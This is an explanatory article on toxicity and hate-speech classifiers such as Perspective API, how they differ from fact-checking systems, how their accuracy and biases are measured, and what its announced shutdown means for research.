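# Detecting Unempathetic and Oppressive Speech with Machine Learning, and How It Differs from Fact-Checking

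## What hostility classifiers and fact-checkers each judge

A hostility classifier is a program that labels text as toxic, hateful, dehumanising, condescending or unempathetic. Publishers use these programs to screen reader comments, platforms to find posts for removal, and language model developers to filter training text. A fact-checking system instead compares a claim with evidence and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Both may process the same post, and either can reduce its audience, so people tend to group them together as tools against harmful content. Four invented sentences about scissors illustrate the difference.

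| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "About one person in ten is left-handed, and they should stop whining about scissors." | "About one person in a thousand is left-handed, and they should stop whining about scissors." |
| Respectful | "About one person in ten is left-handed, and they deserve scissors that work." | "About one person in a thousand is left-handed, and they deserve scissors that work." |

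About a tenth of people are left-handed, so a fact-checking system with a decent encyclopaedia should support both sentences on the left and refute both on the right, regardless of tone. A hostility classifier should pick out the top row, which it can do without data on how many people are left-handed. Changing "ten" to "a thousand" reverses only the fact-checking verdict, while swapping the ending reverses only the tone. Since all four combinations can occur, neither system's answer can be inferred from the other's.

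A real hostile message can contain several claims or none. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, had experts sort the 633 statements in 227 hateful messages from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The experts judged 314 worth fact-checking, 117 factual but trivial, and 202 to be opinions, wishes or rhetorical questions, which cannot be fact-checked. Some of the factual statements were false, and others were true but used to mislead. The messages came from the longest arguments on the forum, so a random sample of online abuse, much of it a few words long, would probably contain even less to check.

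The two properties can still be correlated. In the same collection, OpenAI's moderation tool gave hateful messages with at least one claim worth checking an average harassment score of 0.73, against 0.61 for hateful messages without one, a small but significant difference. When Ocampo and colleagues told twelve language models which claims were worth checking, the three largest models got better at spotting hate and the four medium-sized ones got worse. Factual content is therefore a fairly unreliable clue to hostility.

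### The kinds of hostility

Toxicity is the broadest category. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Google's comment-scoring service Perspective API, defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxic language can target anyone, while hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Calling a referee a useless clown is toxic, but it is not hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that some researchers had used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference.

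Hate speech can also be perfectly polite. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes twice over, once for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and once for intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism). They found both in 31% of the memes and neither in 50%. A further 13% were rude but tolerant, and 6% were intolerant in a civil tone. That last figure looks small until one sets it against the 37% of memes that were intolerant at all: about one intolerant meme in six would get past a filter that listened only for rudeness. (The memes come from a benchmark built to contain a lot of hate, so the percentages are no guide to memes in general.)

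Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hostility expressed through implication, stereotype or coded words, without slurs or insults. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection that collects definitions from several datasets, lists it alongside "inferiority language", which implies that one group or person is worth less than another. Inferiority language includes dehumanisation, which means describing or treating people as less than fully human, for instance by comparing them with animals or machines.

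Condescending language treats a group as inferior or pitiable, often with kind intent. "These poor families just need somebody to show them how to live" is condescending even though it contains no rude words. Lack of empathy need not involve a group, and it shows up only in relation to what someone else has said. "Plenty of people lose their jobs" is an ordinary remark in an economics lecture but a cold reply to a friend who lost hers this morning, though it is equally true in both settings.

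Oppressive speech helps put or keep a group in a lower position, whether or not it is rude. Much hate speech and some condescension do this. So does a polite notice that a club does not admit women, but the insult to the referee does not.

Researchers have not settled the borders between these categories. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that 23 reported no definition, 71 borrowed one and 41 wrote their own. They doubt that a complete definition exists, since each one reflects the concerns of whoever wrote it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, describe how the same post can therefore be lawful, removable under a platform's rules, and labeled "toxic" in one dataset and "nontoxic" in another, without any of the people responsible making a mistake.

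### Speech that changes what is allowed

Oppressive speech needs more explanation than the rest because it is not obvious how a remark by someone without authority could lower anyone's position. In *Beyond Speech Acts*, the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan (2022) starts from an invented case. A white man walks up to an Asian woman he has never met, angrily tells her that he lost his job because of "your virus", and orders her to go back where she belongs.

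On one view of language, the man has expressed a political opinion, which assumes that the virus is somehow the woman's and that she does not belong in the United States. Both assumptions are false, so the remedy is to say so. A fact-checker would handle the incident in roughly this way. McGowan has practical complaints about the remedy, such as that the woman should not have to argue with a threatening stranger, but her main objection is that it misses most of what the man did.

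Some utterances clearly do more than describe. When a college president says that smoking is prohibited in college buildings from October 15th, her saying so creates the ban. It does so because she has the authority to make rules, she intends to make one, and everybody can see that she does. The man on the pavement meets none of these conditions. Other philosophers have tried to show that he has some unofficial authority, which comes from a long history of racism or from the silence of bystanders. McGowan is not convinced, and the man does not seem to be trying to make a rule anyway.

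McGowan's own answer uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a "conversational score", a running record of everything that bears on what people may properly say next. Suppose she is chatting with a neighbour about his dog, Logan, and mentions that her own dog, Braun, hates being left alone. From then on "the dog" means Braun, and using the phrase for Logan would be a mistake. She has changed what is permissible in the conversation without authority, without meaning to, and almost without noticing. McGowan argues that this happens all the time because general norms (be relevant, be intelligible) govern every conversation, and what they require at any moment depends on what people have said so far. Each contribution therefore changes the score, and with it what people may say next.

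The same goes for any activity with norms. In checkers, for example, one player's move makes it permissible for the opponent to move. Speaking to a stranger in the street is a move in social life, and the local norm it creates depends on the state of the encounter, the move itself, and the general norms in force. The man mistreats the woman because she is Asian, in a society whose general norms already disadvantage non-white people. McGowan concludes that there is fairly good reason to think his words make it acceptable, there and then, to treat her as an inferior. His words draw this power from the surrounding culture.

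A permission cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because it doesn't describe anything. "The dog" came to mean Braun regardless of the facts about Braun. Similarly, the man may really have lost his job, and a bystander may refute the part about the virus, but neither settles what has become acceptable to do to the woman. *Un-ringing the Bell* (Simpson, 2013) discusses a case from McGowan's earlier work in which a factory worker boasts crudely to a colleague about a woman he slept with. Every detail of the boast could be true, but McGowan still compares it to a sign saying that people may treat women as second-class citizens here and now. She also thinks such remarks are harder to take back than to make. Simpson suggests this is because it is easier to bring an idea to people's attention than to remove it.

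Simpson is sympathetic to McGowan's account but sees a gap in it. McGowan treats sexist speech as a move in the system that oppresses women, while her opponents think unequal pay and unequal jobs do the damage and the speech is a by-product. This disagreement is partly about cause and effect, and Simpson would like data on it, for example on whether people who have just heard women called a demeaning name judge confident women more harshly. McGowan's account also implies that a man who makes a sexist remark changes a norm even if everyone who hears him treats him as a crank, and it is not clear that he does. She admits that philosophers cannot determine on their own which norms are in force and need help from social science.

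The judgement is also hard to automate because a program given only the sentence has no information about the state of the encounter or the norms around it. If McGowan is right that speakers barely notice the effect, professional annotators will sometimes miss it too.

Slurs make it easier to see that hostility is separate from truth. Suppose "them" in "Three of them moved into the building" is replaced first with the ordinary name of an ethnic group, then with a slur for the same group. A fact-checker would count the new tenants and reach the same verdict both times, though only the version with the slur is hostile. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that a slur and its neutral counterpart refer to the same people and share their literal content. Damirjian (2021), in *Rethinking Slurs*, argues against that assumption, and Foster thinks the two terms merely overlap, as "chick flick"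 and "romantic comedy" do. Stojnic and Lepore (2026) go further and dispute that a slur's meaning is the key to its offensiveness. The example still works on these views, since it requires only that the two words *can* describe the same tenants.

### What would change the answer

A hostility classifier estimates the probability that people would give a text a particular label. When a written policy replaces people's reactions as the standard, the classifier estimates the probability that the policy, properly applied, would give the text that label. Berezin and colleagues write the usual set-up as *y = f(x)*, where *x* is the text on its own and *y* is a label or score.

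A fact-checking system takes evidence as a second input, alongside the claim. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a function *F(C, E) → y*, where *C* is the claim, *E* is the retrieved evidence, and *y* is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *OpenFC* (2026) adds a fourth verdict for conflicting credible evidence and sets a cut-off date for the evidence. The date matters because a claim that lacks evidence in March may have plenty in June. A careful system abstains when evidence is missing. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) withdraws a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" unless it has a confidence of at least 0.6 in one or more passages that back that verdict.

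This suggests that the two judgements can be told apart by what would change them. New evidence can change the verdict on the claim, while a new speaker, audience or norm can change the judgement of hostility. If a large new survey found that one person in five is left-handed, the verdict on "about one person in ten" would have to change, but the remark about whining would be just as rude. If instead the writer were left-handed and teasing other left-handers in a club newsletter, the number would be as accurate or inaccurate as before, but many readers would no longer call the sentence hostile.

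Berezin and colleagues give the example of a slur, which can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity between insiders, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderation decision. They even say that an abusive message in Chinese, sent to someone who reads no Chinese, is low in toxicity in that exchange because it hurts nobody. Not everyone will agree, since a platform that cares about intent would presumably still want to know about the message.

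The test concerns the *right* answer. A classifier given only the text will give the slur the same score in all three settings because its input is the same. This is one reason such classifiers wrongly flag reclaimed words.

The division is imperfect because people's opinions affect fact-checking too. Zhang and colleagues built their dataset from Community Notes, where X users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. Those ratings decide which posts count as refuted. In about a third of the conflicts between notes, contributors disagreed about whether the post needed a note at all. Still, the ratings stand in for the state of the evidence, and better evidence could show them to be wrong. With toxicity, readers' reactions are a large part of what is being measured, and it is much less clear what could show them *all* to be wrong.

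Detecting lies is a third task, because a lie is a mismatch between what people write and what they believe. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) point out in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that a true statement can be deceptive if its author does not believe it.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest hostility classifier is a list of forbidden words. It is easy to build and run, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. But it also flags victims who quote an insult to complain about it, and it misses every hostile sentence made of ordinary words, including the two about scissors (unless "whining" is on the list).

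A trained classifier learns from examples. Annotators read and label thousands of posts, and the developers usually take the majority vote on each post as its gold label, the answer they treat as correct. The program turns each post into numbers, predicts a label, compares it with the gold label and adjusts its internal weights to bring the next prediction a little closer. After many rounds it can score posts that no annotator has seen, typically with a number between 0 and 1. It can pick up patterns that no word list would contain, but it also picks up its annotators' habits and the peculiarities of the posts they read. Wang and colleagues found that the makers of 73 of their 135 datasets had used keywords to find posts for labelling, which can easily leave a dataset with few examples of implicit hate.

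A prompted language model can judge text without training examples for the task. The user gives it a policy prompt, which is a written rule together with the text to judge. One prompt in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in African languages, contains definitions of "hate", "abuse" and "neutral", followed by the tweet and a question about which definition applies. The user can change the rule by editing a sentence, but small choices of wording also become part of the standard. The *AfriHate* prompt defines neutral language as free of any bad language, so a cheerful swear word between friends does not count as neutral. Ocampo and colleagues also note that some models favour whichever label comes first.

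The field has moved steadily towards transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025. Just over 55% of the studies used large language models or other transformers, but only 30.4% dealt fully with implicit hate.

### Counting the mistakes

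Researchers test these systems by measuring precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that the system was right to flag. Recall is the share of the target texts that it flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. Its classifier finds 90 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 posts. The moderators therefore receive 585 flagged posts, of which only 90 are hateful, even though the classifier labels about 95% of all posts correctly.

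- Recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%.
- Precision is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%.
- F1 is about 0.26.

More than five in six flags are false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system gets right, does not reflect this. It is about 95% here, and a program that never flagged anything would get 99%.

Precision drops when hateful posts are rare. On 5,000 hateful posts and 5,000 harmless ones, the same classifier would find 4,500 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 250 of the harmless ones, for a precision of about 95%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of posts used to calculate it. Hartmann and colleagues make a related criticism of Perspective, whose developers adjusted its scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real stream of comments.

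Uneven label counts can also make a fact-checker's accuracy misleading. Zhang and colleagues report 86.0% accuracy on their collection of posts with conflicting notes, but 81% of those posts are labeled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 81% accurate. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two labels, is 64.5%, compared with 50% for that program.

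Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as hostile. Raising the threshold can't add flagged posts, so recall falls or stays the same, while precision usually rises. Ocampo and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool on their 521 hateful and harmless messages, using different thresholds for its hate score. The F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.81 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.66 at 0.5, where many people would start, and 0.40 at 0.9. The tool's harassment score did about equally well at any threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, so a threshold that suits one score can be a poor choice for another.

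All of these figures take the gold labels for granted. To find out how far the annotators agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say two annotators read 100 posts, each calls 20 of them hostile, and they give the same answer on 88. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "hostile" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both "not hostile" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

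(0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.63

Perfect agreement would give a score of 1, and chance agreement would give 0. The score is much lower than 88% because most of the agreement is on posts that neither annotator found hostile. They agreed on only 14 of the 26 posts that at least one of them called hostile.

With real annotators the drop can be steeper. In the meme study, two experts agreed on incivility 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77. One of those experts and a trained non-expert agreed 71% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.39. Some of the experts' advantage may come from the procedure, because Herrmann and colleagues held a session to align interpretations and then sent the memes the experts had disagreed on back for a second round of labelling.

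Agreement about truth can be higher. When Zhang and colleagues asked three trained annotators to label 500 of their posts, Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two people, was 0.82. Agreement was lower when Ocampo and colleagues asked experts which claims deserved a fact-check, with kappa between pairs of experts ranging from 0.49 to 0.63. Whether a claim matters enough to check is a judgement about the public's interests, and looking up facts won't settle it.

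## Perspective API: scoring toxic comments

For most of the past decade, researchers who wanted a toxicity score got it from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returned a set of scores for a piece of text in about a tenth of a second. Publishers used the same scores to sort reader comments.

The service grew out of joint work with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, on personal attacks in the encyclopaedia's discussion pages. Some 4,000 annotators took part, and Jigsaw's *Research* page lists the resulting dataset of 100,000 comments, each judged by ten people on whether it was a personal attack. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Hartmann and colleagues think the timing, price, speed and Google's name all helped. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests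 a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It eventually covered 18 languages.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, less than four weeks away as of 5 December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a standalone service of this kind.

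### One comment, six scores

Suppose a reader replies to a comment under a newspaper article about cycle lanes: "Did you even read this? Only an idiot would think it saves money." The newspaper's software sends that text to Perspective without the article, the earlier comment, or any information about the writer. Perspective returns six scores between 0 and 1, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The toxicity and insult scores would probably be high and the others low. None of the scores measures whether it is true that cycle lanes save money.

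Perspective leaves its users to decide what to do with a score. If a comment has a toxicity score of 0.8, a newspaper with a threshold of 0.7 would hold it for a moderator, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would publish it at once. Many researchers use only the toxicity score and convert it to a yes or no at 0.5 or 0.7, often without explaining the choice. Hartmann and colleagues report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment could go unscored. Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this limit.

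The model learned to produce these scores from annotators' labels, so the annotators' instructions affect the scores. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators apply the label if *either* condition was true.

"You magnificent idiot, you actually did it!" is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave a conversation. Someone who politely answers every post with the same long message may well make people leave. Neither is clearly toxic under the public definition, but both could be under the annotators' instructions. People who relied on the public definition when using the scores were therefore measuring something broader than it described.

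### Whether toxic comments drive people away

The second half of the definition is a prediction about behaviour that could be false. If toxic comments make people leave, hiding them should make people stay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw and did. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group of them, without notice, and continued for six weeks.

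The extension used Detoxify to identify toxic text. Detoxify is an open model trained on Jigsaw's public data, and its definition of toxicity is almost the same as Perspective API's. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, a threshold the researchers took to mean that about three in ten annotators would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

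Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there. An index that combined time, clicks, posts and other activity on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small drop where the definition implies a rise. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not act on anything they wrote.

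A survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity, though they did not necessarily enjoy what they read. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one than to read neutral ones, but no such evidence for a post that only contained swearing.

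The experiment weakens Jigsaw's premise but doesn't quite refute it. Leaving a discussion is different from leaving Facebook. The figures are also averages over everyone who saw the posts, most of whom presumably weren't the people under attack, and the experiment couldn't recruit anyone whom abuse had already driven off these platforms. The experiment does undermine the idea that a toxic comment has one typical effect on its readers. Jigsaw's annotators had to guess that effect from the text, and nobody checked their guesses against who actually left. The definition thus contains a factual claim about each comment that evidence could settle, but the gold labels come from opinion.

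### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so the scores can overstate how likely a real comment is to be toxic. A short calculation shows roughly by how much.

Take the case most favourable to Perspective, in which exactly 70% of the comments that score 0.7 on the balanced dataset are toxic. The odds that such a comment is toxic are then 7 to 3. Because the two kinds of comment are equally common in that dataset, a score of 0.7 must be 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as frequent among toxic comments as among harmless ones. Now move to a newspaper where 2% of comments are toxic, so that the odds before looking at the score are 2 to 98. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds after seeing a score of 0.7 are

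(2 ÷ 98) × (7 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.048

which is a probability of about 4.5%. Fewer than one in twenty comments with that score would be toxic.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change their order, so it hardly matters to a moderator who only wants to know which comments to read first. But it matters a lot to a researcher who counts the tweets scoring above 0.7 and reports the total as the amount of toxicity on Twitter.

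The effect of missing context is harder to measure. Jigsaw's own researchers found that annotators who could see the surrounding conversation changed a significant share of their labels, some towards toxic and some away from it. Oddly, giving classifiers the same context did not noticeably improve them. Like most classifiers of the period, Perspective scored text in isolation. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but they acknowledge that this would mean handling more personal data about people who are already targets of abuse.

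Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, objects more fundamentally to the category of toxicity itself. Companies that write about toxicity tend to contrast healthy, civil, rational speech with unhealthy, emotional speech. Chronis examined a dataset for rewriting toxic sentences politely and found that the rewriting preserves what a sentence refers to but neglects its poetic, expressive and social functions. On this account, people who build toxicity tools think of speech somewhat as a fact-checker does, valuing the claim and treating the way it is said as incidental. Chronis argues that the result can favour the speaking style of white men. It would also disadvantage people who are angry for a good reason.

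### Sentences that mention a group

Jigsaw's researchers found early on that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. The model had probably learned to treat words for minorities as signs of toxicity because they appeared often in abusive comments and rarely in friendly ones. Jigsaw published the finding and then ran a public competition to reduce this bias, using about two million comments from a defunct commenting platform, with labels for the identities they mentioned.

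*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of tests that can locate this sort of fault. The researchers interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at 16 charities and campaign groups, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do. They tested each one with short sentences that have an obvious right answer. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that closely resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. The researchers then removed ambiguous cases, which left 3,728 sentences.

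They ran Perspective on these in December 2020. They used a threshold of 0.5 on the identity attack score, which is the closest of the six scores to hate speech.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Right answer | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants." | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Implied contempt | A group "belong in a zoo" | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Swearing that attacks no group | A curse about a bad day | Not hateful | 98.0% |
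| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims." | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Praise of a group | "I love immigrants." | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Objection to hate, without a quotation | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | Not hateful | 18.4% |
| Objection to hate, with a quotation | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Hateful statement turned round by a negation | "No Muslim deserves to die." | Not hateful | 3.8% |

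Perspective was more accurate on swearing than one might expect, so it was doing more than looking up bad words. Yet it marked nearly half the compliments as identity attacks and got only five of the 133 negated sentences right. It would often have flagged people's objections to abuse along with the abuse itself. It also did poorly on reclaimed slurs.

Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences in the set and 48.2% of the harmless ones, or 76.6% overall. A program that labeled every sentence hateful would have scored 68.8%, because that share of the sentences is hateful. Two academic classifiers scored lower than that, at 63.2% and 60.2%. Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups the sentences mention, while one of the academic models was 35% accurate on sentences about women and around 70% accurate on those about every other group.

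A high score on HateCheck would not have proved much, as Röttger and colleagues warn, because the test sentences are about nine words long, have no context, and exclude disputed cases such as jokes. A low score is more informative, because it shows that a classifier fails even on simple sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die." Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since the 2020 tests, so those figures may not describe the version it is about to switch off. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of those languages.

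### A day on Twitter

Tests on invented sentences can't show how well a classifier handles ordinary posts, most of which are neither hateful nor about hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew a random sample from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. It took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in total. Three trained annotators labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority decided.

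Hateful tweets were rare, making up 0.7% of tweets on average, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Rude tweets that attacked no group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

Tonneau and colleagues measured the classifiers by average precision, which does not require choosing a threshold. To calculate it, one ranks the tweets from highest to lowest score, finds the share of tweets up to and including each hateful tweet that are hateful, and averages those shares. If a sample had three hateful tweets and a classifier ranked them first, fourth and tenth, the shares would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision would be 60%. A random ranking would score roughly the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which here is always below 2%.

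The table gives the average precision of Perspective's identity attack score on existing academic datasets and on the random tweets. The last column gives the result for the best openly available classifier that researchers had trained for each language or country.

| | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, random tweets | Best open classifier, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
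| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

For English, the most researched language, performance falls by a factor of almost six between the academic datasets and the real day of tweets. It is still about 25 times better than a random ranking, since only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, but a platform that deleted the tweets Perspective ranked highest would delete many that broke no rule on hate. The exact figures are uncertain because some samples contain very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya, 430 for India), but the general drop is too large and too consistent to be an accident of sampling.

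The classifiers did poorly partly because they mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country ranked highest, about a third on average were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted hateful remarks to discuss them, and HateCheck had already found that classifiers mistake such quotes for hate. Academic datasets also contain little political hate, which made up much of the hate on that day (up to 66%, in German). Across the twelve samples, classifiers did better where the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no detectable difference.

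*HateDay* and *HateCheck* also treat political hate differently. *HateDay* gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, while *HateCheck* gives "Death to all capitalists" as an example of a sentence that is not hateful, because capitalists are not a protected group. A classifier that treats the two sentences alike will get one of them wrong. Fact-checkers who disagree about a claim can at least look for better evidence, but more evidence about Greens or capitalists would not help here, because the two teams define hate speech differently.

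Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public classifiers are too inaccurate to remove posts by themselves, and they estimate how much human review would be needed. If moderators read the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, which is 5.1 million tweets a day in English, they would find between 70% and 90% of the hate in most of the samples. If they read only the top 1%, they would usually find 20% to 40%. Platforms have private models and information about their users that outsiders lack, so they may well need less review.

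### Scores in published research

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and identified 241 that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 include it among the classifiers they test, 18 critique it, and 140 use it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The first author sorted the papers by hand and had a language model check the results. The two agreed on 97% of decisions about which papers to include but only 80% of decisions about type of use, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown.

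Researchers have used Perspective's scores to measure incivility, and any error in the scores becomes an error in their findings. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin, who compared the scores with human coding of incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 they could get at any threshold was 0.33, which a system would score if a third of its flags were right and it found a third of the uncivil tweets. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already compared Perspective with manual annotations of news and judged it inadequate for measuring incivility there. These results don't prove that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity, because political incivility is different. A politician can be very uncivil in language that would be acceptable in any comment section.

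The scores also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, re-examined RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective in 2020 and chosen equal numbers from each of four toxicity bands. Each sentence is split in two, and the first half is the prompt a language model has to continue.

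In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective. The top band shrank from about 25,000 sentences to 5,228. Roughly 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which they report as a net drop of 49%, though the two counts give 46%. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime, with good reason, because slurs and coded language change. It did not number the versions or announce every update, so people relying on the old scores could not have known that the scoring had changed.

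The update also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark that had ranked 37 of them, used Perspective to score the text they wrote. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored that text in April 2023, the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, while the models ranked least toxic hardly moved. Fact-checking verdicts also go out of date, but normally because somebody has learned something about the claim, whereas these rankings changed because Jigsaw had updated Perspective.

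Comparisons between languages are also unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues report that one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This is only one word, but it suggests how much abuse a Hindi-speaking moderator might have to find without the tool's help. In *Toxic Bias*, by contrast, Gianluca Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. As a result, a platform with a fixed threshold would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets.

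### One tool as both filter and examiner

Some language model developers used Perspective to filter their training data, removing text it scored as toxic. Google and DeepMind both reported doing this. After training, the developers or others used Perspective again to measure the toxicity of the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same tool for both steps conceals its mistakes.

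When Perspective is used both to filter training data and to test the language model, the two errors described above can do damage without showing up in the final score. If the filter removes sentences like "I am a gay man" because it wrongly scores them as toxic, the model sees few of them in training and seldom writes one. Perspective then finds little to penalise at the test stage, so the model scores well because it has learned less about gay men. The Hindi insult, scored at 0.10, passes the filter. The model may learn and repeat it, and Perspective scores it at 0.10 again.

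In an even more circular practice, researchers have used Perspective's scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, then judged those classifiers by how well they matched Perspective. A classifier that had learned to tell compliments from insults better than Perspective would score lower for it. Researchers can avoid this by having people label the test data, or at least by using a different tool to label it. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on how these steps are connected and did not measure how much bias the circularity adds. The amount probably varies a lot with how strictly a developer filters.

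### The case for Perspective, and what replaces it

Researchers could collect much of the evidence against Perspective because Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions, advice on thresholds and its own studies of bias, including one which found that annotators' identities affect how they label comments about identity. Hartmann and colleagues concede that nothing comparable is available for Perspective's closed competitors, and that the amount of criticism does not indicate that Perspective was worse than those competitors.

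Perspective may well have been better than most of the alternatives available to researchers. On the random tweets, it beat the open classifiers in every language except German, where it lost by half a percentage point. It also lost clearly in Nigeria, to a classifier whose training definition had partly shaped the test's annotation guidelines. Tonneau and colleagues attributed its lead to Jigsaw building it for unfamiliar, real-world text, while academics tended to build models that did well on academic datasets. Perspective also beat two small general-purpose language models from 2024, though that is a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

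Perspective seems to have worked best when publishers used it to help human moderators, as The New York Times did. Its moderators could overrule the tool, and even a ranking with many mistakes is useful to someone with thousands of comments to read. A browser extension called Tune also used Perspective to let readers choose how much toxicity to see.

None of the replacements Hartmann and colleagues examined solves the problems they describe. Detoxify, the open model from the hiding experiment, covers seven languages and uses Jigsaw's data and therefore its idea of toxicity. Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free, and its owner can change the model without changing its name. Newer models that read a written policy let users supply their own definition, but then each user may measure something different.

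Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and saved the scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with those scores after Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Without them, nobody will be able to score a new comment the way Perspective did, or find out why it gave an old comment a particular score.

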